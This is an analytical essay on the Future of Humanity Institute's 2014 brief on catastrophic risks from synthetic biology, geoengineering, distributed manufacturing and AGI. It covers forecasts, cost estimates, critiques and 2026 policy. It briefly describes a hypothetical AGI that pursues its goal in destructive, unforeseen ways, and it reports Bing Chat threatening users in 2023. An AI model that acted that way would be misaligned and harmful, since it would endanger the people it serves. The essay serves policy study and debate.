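# "Unprecedented Technological Risks": the 2014 Oxford policy brief on governing new technologies before disaster strikes

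## What the brief is and what it says about four technologies

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* is a twelve-page policy brief about unprecedented catastrophes that new technologies could cause. Seven researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, published it in September 2014. They discuss synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think and plan in every domain that humans can. Past frequencies cannot give the probability of an event that has never happened. The researchers want governments to prepare before the technologies arrive.

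*Unprecedented Technological Risks* was written for national governments and intergovernmental agencies. By March 2014, several people involved in policy had seen a draft. One of them asked for a stack of printed copies to hand out at the office, according to Grace (2014) in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*.

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* uses "global catastrophe" loosely, for an event that kills a large part of the world's population, in the hundreds of millions or billions, or does comparable damage worldwide. "Existential risk" is narrower. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter that two of the brief's seven authors wrote later that year for the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, defines it as a risk of humanity's premature extinction or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its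 potential. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe without being an existential one.

### The authors and their institutions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. It began with three salaried researchers besides its director, grew to about 40 staff, and closed on 16 April 2024 after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). In 2014 Bostrom was still its director and Nick Beckstead worked there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh divided his time between FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012 with him as executive director. Toby Ord belonged to an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology, and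 William MacAskill to the university's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

The remaining two, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Niel Bowerman, came from the Global Priorities Project (GPP), which coordinated and wrote the brief. FHI ran GPP jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. By GPP's own count, all its work in 2014 took only about 14 months of full-time labour, including summer interns, and the brief was one of several projects that year.

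Bostrom, the brief's best-known author, also published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book began in 2009 as a chapter on AI in a planned book on existential risk, but according to Sandberg, the chapter grew much longer than intended. By the time the brief appeared, Bostrom had spent about five years on AGI, one of its four technologies, which the brief covers in about a page.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

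The brief opens with the atomic bomb, as a case in which an unprecedented risk did materialise. The first atomic bomb was a thousand times more destructive than other weapons, the authors write, and hydrogen bombs multiplied that by a thousand again, which makes a factor of a million altogether. It also happened fast. Six years separate Albert Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The result was a standing risk of hundreds of millions of deaths, and the authors quote President Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of nuclear holocaust had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". (Beckstead and Ord supply the context, which the brief leaves out: Kennedy was talking about the Cuban missile crisis.)

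The atomic bomb is a little awkward as evidence about speed. It took only six years because a government at war was trying very hard to build it, so it shows how quickly a determined state can move more than how a technology might catch states unawares. The comparison works better for control, where the brief uses the bomb as a contrast. A nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, both rare and possible to guard. The new technologies, once somebody has developed them, may have no such bottleneck, and small countries or even terrorist groups could get hold of them.

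### Four routes to catastrophe

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological devices and systems. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" predicts great medical benefits from it but warns that the same skills would let someone build new pathogens. Natural selection works against a disease that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone, because it would run out of hosts. But an engineer could combine dangerous traits that rarely occur together in nature. This might take much less knowledge and equipment than a nuclear programme, which is why the brief says a single undetected terrorist group could one day do it.

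To illustrate the worst case, the brief quotes the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who imagined terrorists releasing an altered smallpox virus. The only laboratory work it mentions is a Dutch experiment on bird flu, in passing, among its proposals. Beckstead and Ord handle the subject better. They cite an Australian team that accidentally made a mouse virus far more lethal in 2001, and they set out the dispute over whether risky influenza research helps vaccine development and surveillance enough to justify the risk. They also concede that ordinary pandemics currently pose a greater threat than engineered ones, a useful qualification that the brief omits.

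Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, could cause harm even if nobody intended it. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" gives the example of sulphate aerosols, particles that cool the planet when pumped into the atmosphere, and describes the technology as already within reach in 2014. A country suffering badly from global warming might decide that cooling was in its interest and go ahead alone. The side effects, including drought, acid rain and ozone depletion, could then affect everybody. The brief says little about whether they would amount to a global catastrophe, except that scientists understand the consequences poorly. A case study by Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which accompanies Beckstead and Ord's chapter, describes a more definite mechanism, in which warming could return abruptly if a country relied on aerosols and then suddenly stopped. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh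 add that the world can decline to use geoengineering, at least for now, whereas commercial incentives push some of the other technologies forward.

Distributed manufacturing means making products without centralised factories. The visible example in 2014 was 3D printing, which people had already used to make working firearms at home. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" extrapolates to small home fabricators that would assemble goods atom by atom. Governments control weapons largely by controlling factories and trade, and such a machine would bypass both. The first country to develop one could also suddenly gain economic power, including the ability to mass-produce new weapons, and this could set off an arms race.

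Distributed manufacturing is the weakest of the four cases. The brief's cover says it could spread nuclear weapons much more widely, but the brief also says that the obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is the scarcity of fissile material, and a machine that arranges atoms does not turn one isotope into another. Such a machine might make enrichment equipment easier to build, but the brief doesn't argue this. Beckstead and Ord left distributed manufacturing out of their chapter and kept the other three technologies.

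"Unprecedented Technological Risks" describes two separate dangers from AGI. One is that the technology works and gives whoever controls it too much power. A machine intelligence would have more computing power than any human, communicate faster, and be able to copy and edit itself. The brief argues that progress from roughly human-level AGI to systems far beyond it could therefore be swift. Whoever controlled such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all others. According to the brief, a sufficiently strong edge in any one of strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research or economic productivity would be enough.

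The other danger is an accident during development. Even the simple AI systems of 2014 sometimes completed their tasks in ways their makers had not foreseen. A system more capable than people might likewise pursue its assigned goal in an unforeseen and highly destructive way, even if nobody intended harm and the system was not hostile to anyone. The two dangers call for different precautions, because a system that obeyed its owners perfectly would avoid such accidents but could still concentrate power in their hands. The brief's cover mentions only the strategic advantage in connection with AI.

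"Unprecedented Technological Risks" names only synthetic biology and AGI as threats to the survival of the human race. It describes geoengineering and distributed manufacturing as possible causes of a global catastrophe that humanity would survive.

### The AI forecasts and their sources

AGI is also the only one of the four technologies for which the brief gives probabilities. According to the brief, a 2012 survey found that "the leading AI researchers" saw a 10% chance that AGI able to do most human jobs would arrive within two decades, and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Leading researchers also thought very good outcomes were the most likely, but saw a 7% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome or an existential catastrophe.

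The footnotes do not support this. The one for the dates cites a 2011 report, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey*, which came out a year before the survey it is supposed to document. *Machine Intelligence Survey* describes an informal poll at an FHI conference in January 2011, which collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in fields as distant as literature and sustainable development. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

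The footnote for the 7% figure cites an edited book on global catastrophic risks, with no page number. The same footnote number appears again a page later, beside a sentence on the collapse of civilisation, where the book is a much more natural reference. A note was probably lost in editing.

The brief most likely refers to a survey that Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to the brief's wording. The 2011 poll had set the higher bar of virtually all cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom approached four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited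 AI researchers, from a list they drew up in May 2013. Of those 100, 29 replied.

| Source | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brief | "leading AI researchers" | within two decades | 2050 | not given | 7% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35, mixed fields | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 | no figure in the text |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
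| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The dates in the lower three rows are medians, and the percentages in the last column are means. The brief matches the most-cited group's answers on 2050 and comes close on the risk. Its phrase "within two decades" makes these researchers sound more cautious than they were, because their median date for a 10% chance was only ten years after the brief came out. They also did not think "very good" outcomes were the most likely, giving 20% to "extremely good" and 40% to the milder "on balance good".

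The estimates varied greatly between groups. Participants in the AGI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 24%, while members of the Greek association put it at 6%. The AGI participants were also far more likely to reply (65%, against 10% of the Greek association). "Unprecedented Technological Risks" quotes something near the figure for the most-cited researchers, which is less alarming than the average across all groups. But it omits another result that weakens its case, because it gives little support for a swift transition. Asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching the human level, the most-cited researchers gave a median probability of 5% that it would happen within two years and 50% that it would happen within thirty.

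Beckstead and Ord were soon more careful than the brief they had co-written. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey correctly, except that they presented its means as a median respondent's answers, and they gave four reasons for not taking the numbers at face value. AI researchers are experts in building AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting how those systems will affect society. Past predictions about AI have a mixed record. The probabilities express personal degrees of confidence, not objective chances. And with 29 replies out of 100, the sample may not represent the field.

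Beckstead and Ord also cited evidence from sceptics. About 20 leading researchers had met in February 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the group that looked at long-term outcomes doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, or a large-scale loss of control. Beckstead and Ord fairly complained that the panel had published no reasons for its scepticism and had invited none of the worried researchers. They concluded from the two sources only that nobody could rule the risk out, so governments should look into it. That conclusion holds despite the errors in the brief's footnotes, because it would be much the same whether the figure was 2% or 18%.

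### Expert forecasts in late 2026

Later surveys are much larger. One in 2023 asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses these figures as a baseline for its audience poll. A minority of very high answers can raise a mean to three times the median, which is a reason to be wary of the 8% and 18% from a decade earlier.

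The most systematic recent source on when AGI might arrive is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of its coming by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at prediction, said 2047. Forecasts from many years ago also gave 2050, but the definition of AGI is now stricter. It has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

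The panel's forecast may already be too slow. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Other forecasters expect much faster progress. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that an AI would be able to match the researchers at an AI laboratory some time in 2027 (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*).

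Some people who work on AI and speak publicly about it now estimate the danger at well above the brief's 7%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects higher estimates: about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no stated time limit, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. An average of these estimates wouldn't be meaningful because their horizons and conditions differ, and they may not represent the field because they come from people who chose to speak.

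Academic researchers are still more reluctant to speculate, partly because earlier generations damaged the field's reputation by promising too much. But according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), it has become very hard to find even an academic who will confidently name a concrete task that AI won't be able to do soon.

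## The argument for acting before there is experience

The case for early action does not depend on AGI, or any of the other technologies, arriving by a particular date. In the Future of Humanity Institute's brief, the authors list five worrying features of the new technologies and draw a conclusion about timing. As premises and conclusion, the argument runs:

1. The losses could be enormous: hundreds of millions or billions of deaths, and in some cases human extinction.
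2. The technologies may be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because small states or even private groups could cause a global disaster.
3. They may arrive suddenly and catch governments off guard.
4. Past frequencies cannot give the probability of a catastrophe, so any estimate is partly speculation.
5. Nobody can rely on experience, or on trial and error, to learn how to handle them.
6. Therefore a government that waits until a technology is on the brink of development may act too late. It should start preparing even if no breakthrough looks imminent.

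The conclusion also depends on people being able to do something useful before they know what they are preparing for, a premise that "Unprecedented Technological Risks" leaves unstated. This isn't obvious, because if people can't estimate probabilities from history or run experiments, it is also hard for them to know which precautions work.

The premises fit some technologies better than others. Aerosol cooling was already within reach in 2014, so its arrival would hardly be a surprise. The worry about small groups fits engineered viruses well, but for AGI, "Unprecedented Technological Risks" also warns of nearly the opposite, that one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

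### Where the trial-and-error premise comes from

The brief's claim about trial and error appeared twelve years earlier in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). Bostrom observed that people had learned to handle dangerous animals, car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters because such things had happened many times. Nobody gets a second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so he concluded that societies would have to anticipate new threats and accept the cost of preventing them. Like the brief, the 2002 paper describes protection as a global public good and draws a contrast with nuclear weapons, in this case for nanotechnology, which needs neither rare isotopes nor large, easily recognised factories.

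But Bostrom was writing only about existential risks, and the brief also covers global catastrophes. A disaster that killed a billion people would leave billions of survivors, who would learn a great deal from it. For geoengineering and distributed manufacturing, which the brief does not name as threats to human survival, the premise can only mean that a disaster would do far too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. That is still a good reason to prepare, but governments then have to weigh that harm against the cost of preparing.

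Bostrom also conceded in a footnote that milder events can sometimes help. Small meteor impacts, for example, can be used to estimate how often large ones occur. But he saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom imagined a technology that would let almost anyone destroy the biosphere, and argued that if a country refused to regulate it, others should be ready to use force before any disaster occurred. The brief recommends nothing like this, but the example shows how much someone could justify with the premise if they were confident enough about the danger.

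According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), a recent report on extreme AI risks, *The Essential Convergence*, relies on the same premise that the consequences could be too catastrophic and irreversible for anyone to learn from failure.

### Four reasons for neglect

The brief gives four reasons why governments hadn't already dealt with such a great danger. The first is that protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good. Everyone benefits, so even a large country that pays for it gets only a small part of the value, and each country has an incentive to leave the work to others. For some threats, a single country that refuses to cooperate could undo everyone else's efforts.

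The second is the lack of a precedent. People tend to notice a type of risk after it has caused a disaster. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" also contrasts global public goods with ordinary markets, where a few speculators who think carefully about an unlikely event can move the price, and everyone else benefits from their judgement. Global public goods have no such price, so governments have to agree on how serious a risk is before they can share the cost of reducing it, which is difficult when the event has never happened.

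Third, the costs of regulation fall on a few industries and regulators, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone and are largely invisible when safety measures work, so lobbying is one-sided. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives examples of this from tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. It quotes a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

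The last reason is that many of the people who would benefit are children or not yet born. They have no vote, and politicians who face an election every few years have little incentive to act for them.

These reasons explain why governments would neglect a serious risk, but they don't show that a given risk is serious. Governments also rightly neglect some risks, such as alien invasion.

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" also claims that governments should address unprecedented risks as a single class, because they can assess these risks in similar ways and the sensible responses are often similar. This is persuasive for spotting dangers early, since one office could watch for trouble from both viruses and aerosols, and many countries would struggle to staff a separate office for each. It is less persuasive for controlling the dangers, because a company that sells synthetic DNA can check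 its customers' orders, but such checks do nothing about a government that has decided to cool the planet. Industry lobbying also explains little about geoengineering, where the paper's main concern is a country that acts alone.

### The $200 billion estimate

The authors also put a price on the risk. They took the world's output as $70 trillion a year and assumed that it would stay there for ever. They discounted the future at 3% a year, so that $103 next year counts the same as $100 now. The present value of an endless, constant stream of output is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate:

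$70 trillion ÷ 0.03 ≈ $2,333 trillion

They then took the chance of a technological catastrophe as 10% over a century, or 0.1% a year, and assumed that it would destroy one tenth of this value:

$2,333 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ $233 billion a year

The authors use "exceeds $2,000 trillion" for the present value, which is how they arrive at "at least $200 billion" a year. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

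| Assumptions | Value of removing the whole risk, per year |
|---|---|
| As in the brief | $233 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% | $140 billion |
| Risk of 1% per century | $23 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% and risk of 1% per century | $14 billion |
| Economic growth of 1% a year | $350 billion |
| Output falls by a tenth for 20 years, then recovers fully | $104 billion |

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" points out that leaving out growth makes the estimate cautious. The estimate also leaves out risk aversion and the value of scientific, artistic and moral progress. But the assumed loss is less cautious than it looks, because it is a permanent loss of a tenth of the world's output.

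A more serious limitation is that $200 billion is the value of removing the entire risk. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" calls this the value of "insuring" against catastrophe, which makes it sound as if a government could buy it. A policy that removed 1% of the risk would be worth about $2.3 billion a year, and the calculation doesn't show whether any particular policy would achieve even that. It also ignores the cost of precautions. The full $233 billion is a third of 1% of world output, so on these assumptions, rules that reduced output by more than that would do more economic harm than good, even if they worked perfectly.

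The 10% is the least reliable number. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" says that participants at an Oxford conference in July 2008 put the chance of a "technologically induced global catastrophe" in the next century above 10%. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the participants' answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, an informal survey about disasters before 2100, but the published results contain no figure for technological catastrophe as a whole. The median answer was 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills at least a billion people, 10% for nuclear wars on that scale, 10% for nanotechnology weapons and 5% for superintelligent AI. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%.

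"Above 10%" is a reasonable inference from these answers, because three of the hazards each reach 10%. But one of the three is nuclear war, which does not involve a new technology, and the list does not include geoengineering.

Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total when a question splits a danger into separate parts. They did not report how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most people are.

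Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, add that people who fill in a survey at a conference may influence each other. The paper rates simple opinion surveys as medium for rigour but low for handling uncertainty and for usefulness to policy. The $200 billion figure is therefore best read as illustrating how a small chance of a very large loss can justify substantial spending.

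### Objections and replies

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* admits that its probabilities are speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think policymakers should not use such numbers at all. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a reliable model. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have neither basis, so they are guesses, and they differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median among superforecasters was 0.38%.

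A good track record also does little to show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was exaggerating rare risks. They conclude that a government has no right to restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

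Their argument is about AI, but other technologies raise the same problem. Researchers can sometimes estimate the chance of an unprecedented event from the chances of steps that have precedents. For a pandemic that starts with influenza research, they can multiply the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails. But according to Beard and colleagues, two groups did this with the same simple model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

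Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends the use of rough estimates, arguing that they are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. The worse the possible outcome, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the risk aside. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

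The usual worry about this principle is that it could forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a terrible enough outcome. Price correctly answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those estimates. Price is more convincing about whether to investigate a risk, since a government can do that without knowing the probability to within a factor of ten. But Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about what should come next, because a guess is a poor basis for a burdensome restriction.

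In practice, their position is closer to the brief than it sounds. They want governments to adopt policies that would help on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that uncertainty applies to this claim too, and that the two were now making a confident forecast of their own.

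Trial and error is still partly possible, because small failures can teach people about large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cite computer worms, which caused billions of dollars of damage in the early years of the internet. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better testing, faster patches and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

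AI systems now have a record of smaller failures too, but people can learn only from the ones they hear about. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on its cause. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* raises the same concern about incidents in 2026, including one at RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal. A run of successes can also mislead people, as with Challenger, which had flown safely nine times before it exploded. So the brief's premise is too strong, but a weaker version still supports preparation, because somebody has to set up a way of reporting small failures before they happen.

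Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, is more worried about what early rules would prevent. If inventors must prove that a technology is safe before using it, the public loses products, jobs, economic growth and what the inventors would have learned by experimenting. Rules can also block technologies that would have reduced other dangers. Thierer accepts precaution for a few specific uses, such as pervasive police facial recognition.

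This objection applies more to strict licensing than to the brief, which mostly recommends research, monitoring and emergency planning. But the authors also want to limit some dangerous research in the longer term, and they don't estimate the downsides of doing so.

Bostrom partly agreed with Thierer. In his 2002 paper, he counted a permanent failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster in itself. He proposed speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines and sensors, and slowing down dangerous ones. This only works if governments can tell years in advance which technologies will be protective and which will be dangerous.

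In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp doubt that they can, and also question who is making the judgement. Both worked in the field, Cremer at FHI and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group, based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, has defined existential risk according to its own idea of a good future. Expected-value calculations can then make this group's preferences look objective.

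Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the harm that reacting to a danger can do. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them. In the United States, the threat of sudden nuclear war led to a system in which the president alone can order a launch.

Some of this criticism applies to the brief. Its 10% figure came from a survey at a conference of people interested in catastrophic risk, and Bostrom co-wrote both the survey report and the brief. But the economic estimate doesn't depend on an unusual moral theory. It uses an ordinary discount rate and counts only lost output, and the trillions of possible future people appear in a separate argument about extinction. Cremer and Kemp also accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. They disagree with the field mainly about which other futures count as disasters and who should decide which risks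 are worth taking. A wider public could help make those decisions, but it would still need specialists to explain what an altered virus might do.

### The evidence dilemma

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" anticipated part of this criticism. It said that many of the risks were "still too unknown", and some too far off, for anyone to be confident in policies against a specific outcome. It therefore recommended that governments improve their knowledge and build safety into their institutions so that they could act quickly later. This supplies a modest version of the missing premise, that a government can employ people who would notice a coming disaster without knowing beforehand which disaster it will be.

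The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment, now describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes its explanation. Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. The 2014 brief discusses the danger of waiting at length and covers the drawbacks of acting early in a couple of sentences.

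The 2026 edition keeps the term. The law firm Wiggin quotes it as saying that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

People also disagreed about how much evidence governments should require. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence. Casper and colleagues replied in 2025 that this reasoning could become circular, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. They proposed 15 goals for regulation that would help governments identify and study risks. They also pointed out that five of the article's 17 authors had industry affiliations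 that it didn't disclose. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues' main point is that requiring companies to report what they know takes much less evidence to justify than stopping them from releasing a product. This is hard to dispute, and it is compatible with the position of Bommasani and his co-authors, who asked for a high standard of evidence only for policies that involve heavy commitments.

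Part of the remaining disagreement over restrictions concerns the comparison with nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the brief that AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that if rivals can match the best systems within months, attempts to stop the technology from spreading will keep failing, and governments would do better to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They also favor screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI. This is a difficulty for anyone who uses the brief's premises to argue for controls, because the harder a technology is to contain once it exists, the more urgent it is to act early and the less likely controls are to last.

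LawAI's recent *Radical Optionality* comes closest to the brief's position. It argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to many different scenarios, because there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years and deep uncertainty about what such systems would do. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably support much of that. But they noted in May 2026 that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action even on measures that both sides want, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

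## The recommendations and where they stand in 2026

The authors of the 2014 brief listed sixteen proposals in three groups and offered them as "an informed starting point" for specialists to revise.

| Group | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Learning more | Pay scientists and engineers to report on the risks of their own fields |
| | Include unprecedented risks in horizon scanning and risk registers |
| | Commission an independent review |
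| Safe governance and culture | Make institutions accountable to future generations |
| | Build a safety culture like the nuclear industry's |
| | Give scientists and engineers an anonymous government contact point |
| | Make institutes that do dangerous research insure against catastrophic accidents |
| Longer term | Have a government body oversee public funding of the riskiest research |
| | Register all researchers in particularly dangerous areas |
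| | Make DNA synthesis companies screen orders and check customers |
| | Offer developing countries safe technologies in exchange for safety and monitoring systems |
| | Forecast technological trends and disasters, partly with prediction markets |
| | Fund broad-spectrum vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics |
| | Subsidise safe virtual environments for developing and testing AI |
| | Develop early-warning systems for biological threats |
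| | Plan for the most extreme emergencies |

Only the proposal for virtual environments mentions AI. None of the sixteen proposals mentions geoengineering or distributed manufacturing. The omission of geoengineering is odd, because "Unprecedented Technological Risks" treats aerosol cooling as already possible. Most of the longer-term proposals are mainly about disease.

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" puts knowledge and institutions first because nobody yet knew which outcomes to prevent. Research would help identify them, and better institutions would correct the incentives behind governments' neglect. The longer-term measures would then make disasters less likely and improve the response if one happened. But the brief applies this order loosely. It lists DNA screening among the longer-term measures even though companies could already buy the software. The executive summary puts learning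 more last, after a suggestion for UN guidance on transparency that is missing from the full list.

Governments have since taken many steps that resemble these proposals. The brief did not necessarily cause them, since other people had similar ideas and the Covid-19 pandemic gave governments separate reasons to act.

### An independent review

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommended that a government commission a review of such risks, like the Stern Review on climate change. The review would assess the risks of new technologies in detail and recommend policies. The economist Nicholas Stern wrote his review for the British government in 2006. He concluded that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of world output a year, for ever, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%.

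The nearest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have nominated people to its advisory panel. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

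AI changes so quickly that a regular report suits it better than the single review that "Unprecedented Technological Risks" proposed. But Bengio and his colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, and they summarise the evidence without recommending policies. They also do not compare the cost of acting with the cost of waiting, a comparison that was Stern's main contribution. Governments have therefore adopted the proposal only in part.

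A comparison like Stern's would be hard to produce anyway. Stern could use climate models and a long temperature record, but an economist working on AGI or engineered pandemics would have no such record. A longer study might therefore not improve much on the brief's $200 billion estimate.

### Risk registers and horizon scanning

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommends that governments include unprecedented risks in their horizon scanning and risk registers, "with appropriate timelines". Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of future problems. A risk register lists dangers and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is. The timelines matter because a register that covers only the next two years will omit a danger that is twenty years away.

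The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment whose method GPP later tried to improve. The 2023 edition covers accidents and natural hazards over the next five years, and malicious acts over the next two. It lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure, and does not score it alongside emergencies such as pandemics. Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for misinformation but not for the sudden catastrophe that the brief describes.

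Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wanted more. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, they told a House of Lords committee that government risk assessment should be able to handle global catastrophes and existential risks. They recommended regular, transparent horizon scanning both within and across different kinds of risk. They also warned against studying hazards one at a time, because the harm depends on what a hazard hits. An earthquake, for example, does much more damage where the infrastructure is weak. The same criticism applies to the brief, which treats its four technologies almost entirely separately.

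Biological risks get more attention. A minister wrote in the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an annual progress report, that they "regularly top the National Risk Register". Officials also mention a longer-term danger from mirror biology, the idea of building organisms from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. Nobody has made one, so the risk is unprecedented in the brief's sense. The UK has adopted this proposal in substance for biology and in part for AI.

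### An anonymous contact point

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" proposed a contact point modelled on anti-terrorism hotlines. Scientists and engineers could anonymously report possible accidents and side effects as well as malicious acts, and the staff would know enough to respond quickly. The people who notice a danger first often work for the organisation creating it and may fear losing their jobs if they report it.

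California now has binding rules on reporting dangers from AI. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, employers may not punish employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office.

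The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the act. This protection is narrower than the brief's proposal in one way, because it doesn't cover an engineer who reports worries about a system that breaks no law.

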